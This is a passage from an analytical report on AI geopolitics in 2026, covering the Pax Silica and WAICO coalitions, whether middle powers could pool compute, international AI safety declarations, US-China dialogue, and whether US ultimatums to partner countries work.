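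Support for the United States doesn't guarantee support for its AI projects, even in the Philippines. Tens of thousands of people there have protested against a planned Pax Silica industrial hub the size of 3,000 football fields, according to Focal News' *US and Nine Allies Sign AI Supply-Chain Pact in San Francisco* (2026). Governments that sign declarations still need local residents to accept the factories and data centres that follow.

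### Whether middle powers could pool their resources

*Middle powers* are advanced or large economies that don't build the best AI models themselves, such as Canada, Japan, India and most of Europe. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) argues that their options depend on how the superpowers compete. If both superpowers restrict access to their best models, a middle power has to find a patron and make itself indispensable. If both mainly want sales, it can buy from either. The hardest case is when the United States restricts access while China offers slightly weaker technology cheaply, because a country that takes the cheap option may later find it needed the better one.

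By late 2026 the third situation was the closest to reality, though the United States was selling widely as well as restricting. Some middle-power leaders want to avoid the choice. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said Canada was working with other democracies so that they wouldn't be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the giant cloud companies). Bean lists Canada's absence from Pax Silica among the criticisms of the coalition. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match either superpower alone, but that together they can keep a meaningful degree of choice.

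The middle powers' lag would depend on how much compute they pooled. If the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China about 15 percent, all other countries together have about 10 percent. Suppose the leading American developer uses a fifth of its country's total, or 15 percent of the world's, and that effective compute grows elevenfold a year, as in the earlier calculation of China's lag. If the middle powers pooled the entire 10 percent, their model would be only about two months behind the American developer's. With a quarter of it, the lag would be nine months, and with a tenth, about 14.

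Members of a joint project could probably use closer to a tenth of that capacity, because American companies own much of it and most of it already serves customers. Chinese open-weight models trail the frontier by about seven months and are free to download, so the project might spend billions on a worse model. Its members would control that model and could inspect its training, which may be worth a lot to a defence ministry or a health service but wouldn't give the members a technological lead.

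The EU's plans are on a similar scale. It wants up to five "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip equalled 2.5 H100s, the five would have about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, roughly as many as SpaceX has at its Colossus 2 site alone. Airbus shows that a European partnership can catch up from a weak start if governments keep paying long enough. But Airbus had more than a decade to do this because airliners change slowly.

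AI Frontiers points out that middle powers control neither the compute nor the model weights they need. But the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control parts of the supply chain that the United States can't replace for years. Together they could in principle demand guaranteed access to American models in exchange for chipmaking machines, memory and chips.

The middle powers are unlikely to threaten this openly. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American troops or weapons, and dependence on American protection was the best predictor of how countries treated Huawei. Their factories also use American tools. The middle powers have enough leverage to bargain for better terms within the American coalition, but probably not enough to stay independent of both superpowers.

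### Rules that both sides might accept

Other governments have tried to win agreement on rules without asking anyone to join a bloc. In February 2025, China signed the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, but the United States and Britain refused. A year later, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration at India's AI Impact Summit. Agreement was easier partly because the Indian declaration committed them to so little.

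France tried again on 9 November 2026 with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The signatories write in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) that no state, company or international organisation "can solely manage all these risks". They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

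The companies signed without any threat of punishment, but the promises demanded little of them. Signing therefore isn't good evidence that they think the rules ought to apply to them. It would be better evidence if a signatory delayed a profitable model to keep its promises. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the country's 2027 G20 presidency. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The G20 includes both superpowers as well as India, Indonesia and the EU, so an agreement there would have much wider acceptance than the Paris Call. But the G20 works by consensus, so either superpower could weaken the text until it no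 longer constrained anyone.

Meanwhile, the superpowers have been talking directly. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks contained that promise, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

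These talks make the American demand on Kazakhstan harder to defend. Washington is telling its partners to avoid a Chinese forum on AI while setting up another forum with China. American officials could reasonably answer that talking to a rival isn't the same as joining its coalition, but a government in Astana or Jakarta may still conclude that the superpowers are denying other countries a freedom they allow themselves.

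### Whether forcing a choice works

The closest precedent for the letter is the Obama administration's failed attempt in 2014 and 2015 to persuade its allies to stay out of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a development bank that China was founding in Beijing. Britain announced in March 2015 that it would join, and Germany, France and Italy followed within days. South Korea and Australia joined too, and the bank began with 57 founding members. The United States had offered no comparable source of money, and it didn't punish countries that ignored its advice.

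The United States did better with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. In 2021 the United Arab Emirates refused to drop Huawei in exchange for F-35 fighters. But when American officials later pressed G42 over its links with China, the company sold its Chinese investments and agreed to remove Huawei equipment. G42 needed Nvidia's chips, and no other company made any as good. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and the US government has since approved large exports of Nvidia chips.

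The two cases suggest that an ultimatum works when the United States can withhold something valuable that has no substitute. Advanced chips meet that test in 2026, though less well than before, because Chinese models let a country do a lot with weaker hardware. Membership of Pax Silica doesn't meet it yet because the coalition has little to distribute.

Even a successful ultimatum may do the United States more harm than good. Suppose 20 countries are willing to belong to both coalitions, and under pressure 12 choose Washington and eight choose Beijing. The United States would have kept 12 countries out of an organisation that required little of them, but lost influence over the other eight, which might include suppliers of important minerals. Brazil, for example, is a founding member of WAICO and has the world's largest reserves of rare earths after China.

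So far the threat has had no clear effect on which countries join or leave. Kazakhstan was the only Pax Silica member that had joined WAICO by August, but countries such as Japan and Britain would probably have stayed out anyway. WAICO added nine members in its first month, but most of them joined before they could have known about the letter.

Neither coalition had clearly changed an outcome by early December 2026. The Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking machines are older than Pax Silica and came from separate negotiations with Washington. The closest thing to an effect is G42's offer in February to give continuous proof of where its American chips are and who uses them. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) describes the system as a model for other Pax Silica members. But G42 had good reason to make this offer even without a coalition,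 because Washington decides whether it gets more chips.

If other members copied G42's system, Chinese developers would find it harder to use American chips in secret, which the United States has not been able to prevent alone. That would restrict China far more than persuading Kazakhstan to give up its seat in Shanghai.
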